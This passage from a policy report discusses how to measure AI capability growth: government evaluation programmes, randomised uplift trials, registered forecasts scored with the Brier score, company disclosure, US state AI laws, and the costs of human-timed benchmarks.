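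NIST has also started a separate programme that will grade models on private test data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). If NIST runs old models on that data too, the results could show whether growth outside software is as fast as METR's chart suggests.

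Government testers in different countries could provide the independent second programme, but so far they have mostly worked together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study of a Chinese model, so it can't show how far separate British and American estimates would differ. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading US models. Outsiders can't rerun this comparison without knowing which models it included.

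The same month, a network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods will make national results easier to compare, but any error in those methods will affect every country's results.

### Measuring real work

Better tests still wouldn't show how much AI helps people. Randomised trials can show this, but many developers no longer want to work without AI. A trial could avoid this problem by comparing two AI models. Developers would list their tasks, and a random draw would assign each one to this year's model or last year's. More people would probably join, since nobody would have to give up AI.

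Such a trial would also measure growth directly. If tasks took 20% less time with the newer model, uplift would have grown 1.25-fold, whatever it was to begin with. A trial as precise as METR's in 2025 would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference that large. But developers would have to work on one task at a time, and time saved isn't the same as value added. Draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) (SI means "super intelligence") is open for comment until 22 February.

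Companies could also draw a random sample of the tasks their staff already give to agents and ask experts to judge the results without knowing which model had done the work. With 400 tasks, a measured success rate of 46% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If people attempted some of the same tasks, their failures would give a rough idea of how many tasks were impossible.

The company should keep the sample and a copy of the code from that time, so that later models can attempt the same tasks. In an invented example, agents succeed on 23% of March's tasks in March and 46% of October's tasks in October. The October agents also succeed on 55% of the March tasks. The agents have therefore improved by 32 points on the same work, but the monthly results understate this by 9 points because October's tasks were harder. The company couldn't rerun tasks that depend on live systems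 or a colleague's reply, and leaving them out would again favour self-contained work.

When AI produces a striking result, such as a mathematical proof, outsiders usually do not know how many attempts were made. A company could register its list of problems before starting, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and later publish every outcome with the computing and human help involved. Without registration, the company could shorten the list afterwards.

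### Forecasts that somebody can score

Forecasts are a good test of a claimed growth rate if the forecasters fix the terms in advance. Costa recommends freezing the method and then scoring the results with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score is a common example:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

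The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects an average score of 0.21. Claiming certainty that the event will happen would raise the expected score to 0.30.

A forecast of growth also needs a rule for what happens when the test changes, as METR's did after Cotra made forecasts for the end of 2026. Forecasters could name a fixed set of tasks, or agree beforehand how to convert results from a new set.

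One result will rarely settle a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose the best time horizon is 40 hours. A forecaster who expects it to double every four months predicts 320 hours after a year, while one who expects it to double every six months predicts 160. If METR then measures 300 hours, with an interval from 150 to 600, both predictions are still plausible. Forecasters would learn more by registering predictions for several dates and several tests. If they give 80% intervals, about eight in ten results should fall inside them.

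### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can't get all the evidence they need without the companies' help. Figures for training compute would help outsiders separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Internal scores, dated from when staff could first use each model, would remove the effect of changes in how long companies wait before release. Records of failed runs and discarded versions would show how much selection raised the published scores.

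Anthropic redacted much of this kind of evidence from METR's assessment because it could help competitors. That concern is reasonable for training methods, but many of the figures could be made less sensitive. A company could report compute to the nearest factor of two, or publish internal scores six months late. An outside auditor could check the exact figures and publish only the growth rate. Delayed scores would be enough to measure a long-run trend, but they could not show whether a company had crossed a safety threshold last month.

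State laws require little of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These duties do not include publishing training compute, a series of internal scores or failed runs.

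Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks a threshold like Anthropic's might have to examine an estimate of growth, but the public wouldn't necessarily see the data behind it.

Giving evidence to the federal government wouldn't necessarily make it public either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme after reaching an agreement in September with the non-profit that sued for them.

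### What would remain difficult

Human timings will become much more expensive as AI models take on longer tasks. Four attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would take ten years of working time. At $100 an hour and 160 hours a month, that would cost about $1.9 million, and some of the money could go to timings that can't be used, because METR counts only successful attempts. People could work in parallel, but they would still need a month, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would rise by about 19% in that time.

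Expert estimates, which METR already uses for some tasks, are cheaper. A programme could time people on ten of the 30 tasks, chosen at random, and use the results to correct the estimates for the other 20. But if the estimates are as noisy as METR's have been, timing ten tasks would measure their average error only to within about a factor of two. That uncertainty could easily distort a trend that joins short, timed tasks to long, estimated ones.

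Esposito and Zhang expect writing hard questions to become more expensive too, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. They cite pay data for over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data cover one company and many kinds of work besides writing benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence of what a test would cost. The argument for public funding is stronger. A good test helps regulators, buyers and researchers who don't pay for it, so private organisations have too little reason to spend enough on one.

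Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Researchers can inspect SWE-bench Verified's tasks and tests, but a secret test could contain just as many faults without anyone outside noticing. The programme could let independent experts inspect its tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old tasks once it has replaced them. Secrecy is also incomplete. CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight models on servers it controlled, but it had to send its questions to outside cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

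Evaluators would also need old models to stay available. They can save open-weight models indefinitely, but these are usually some months behind the best closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, yet it was only about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. A panel of open-weight models would therefore not cover roughly the latest six months of progress, which claims of acceleration are usually about. To cover those months, evaluators would need companies to keep their retired models running, unchanged, for years.
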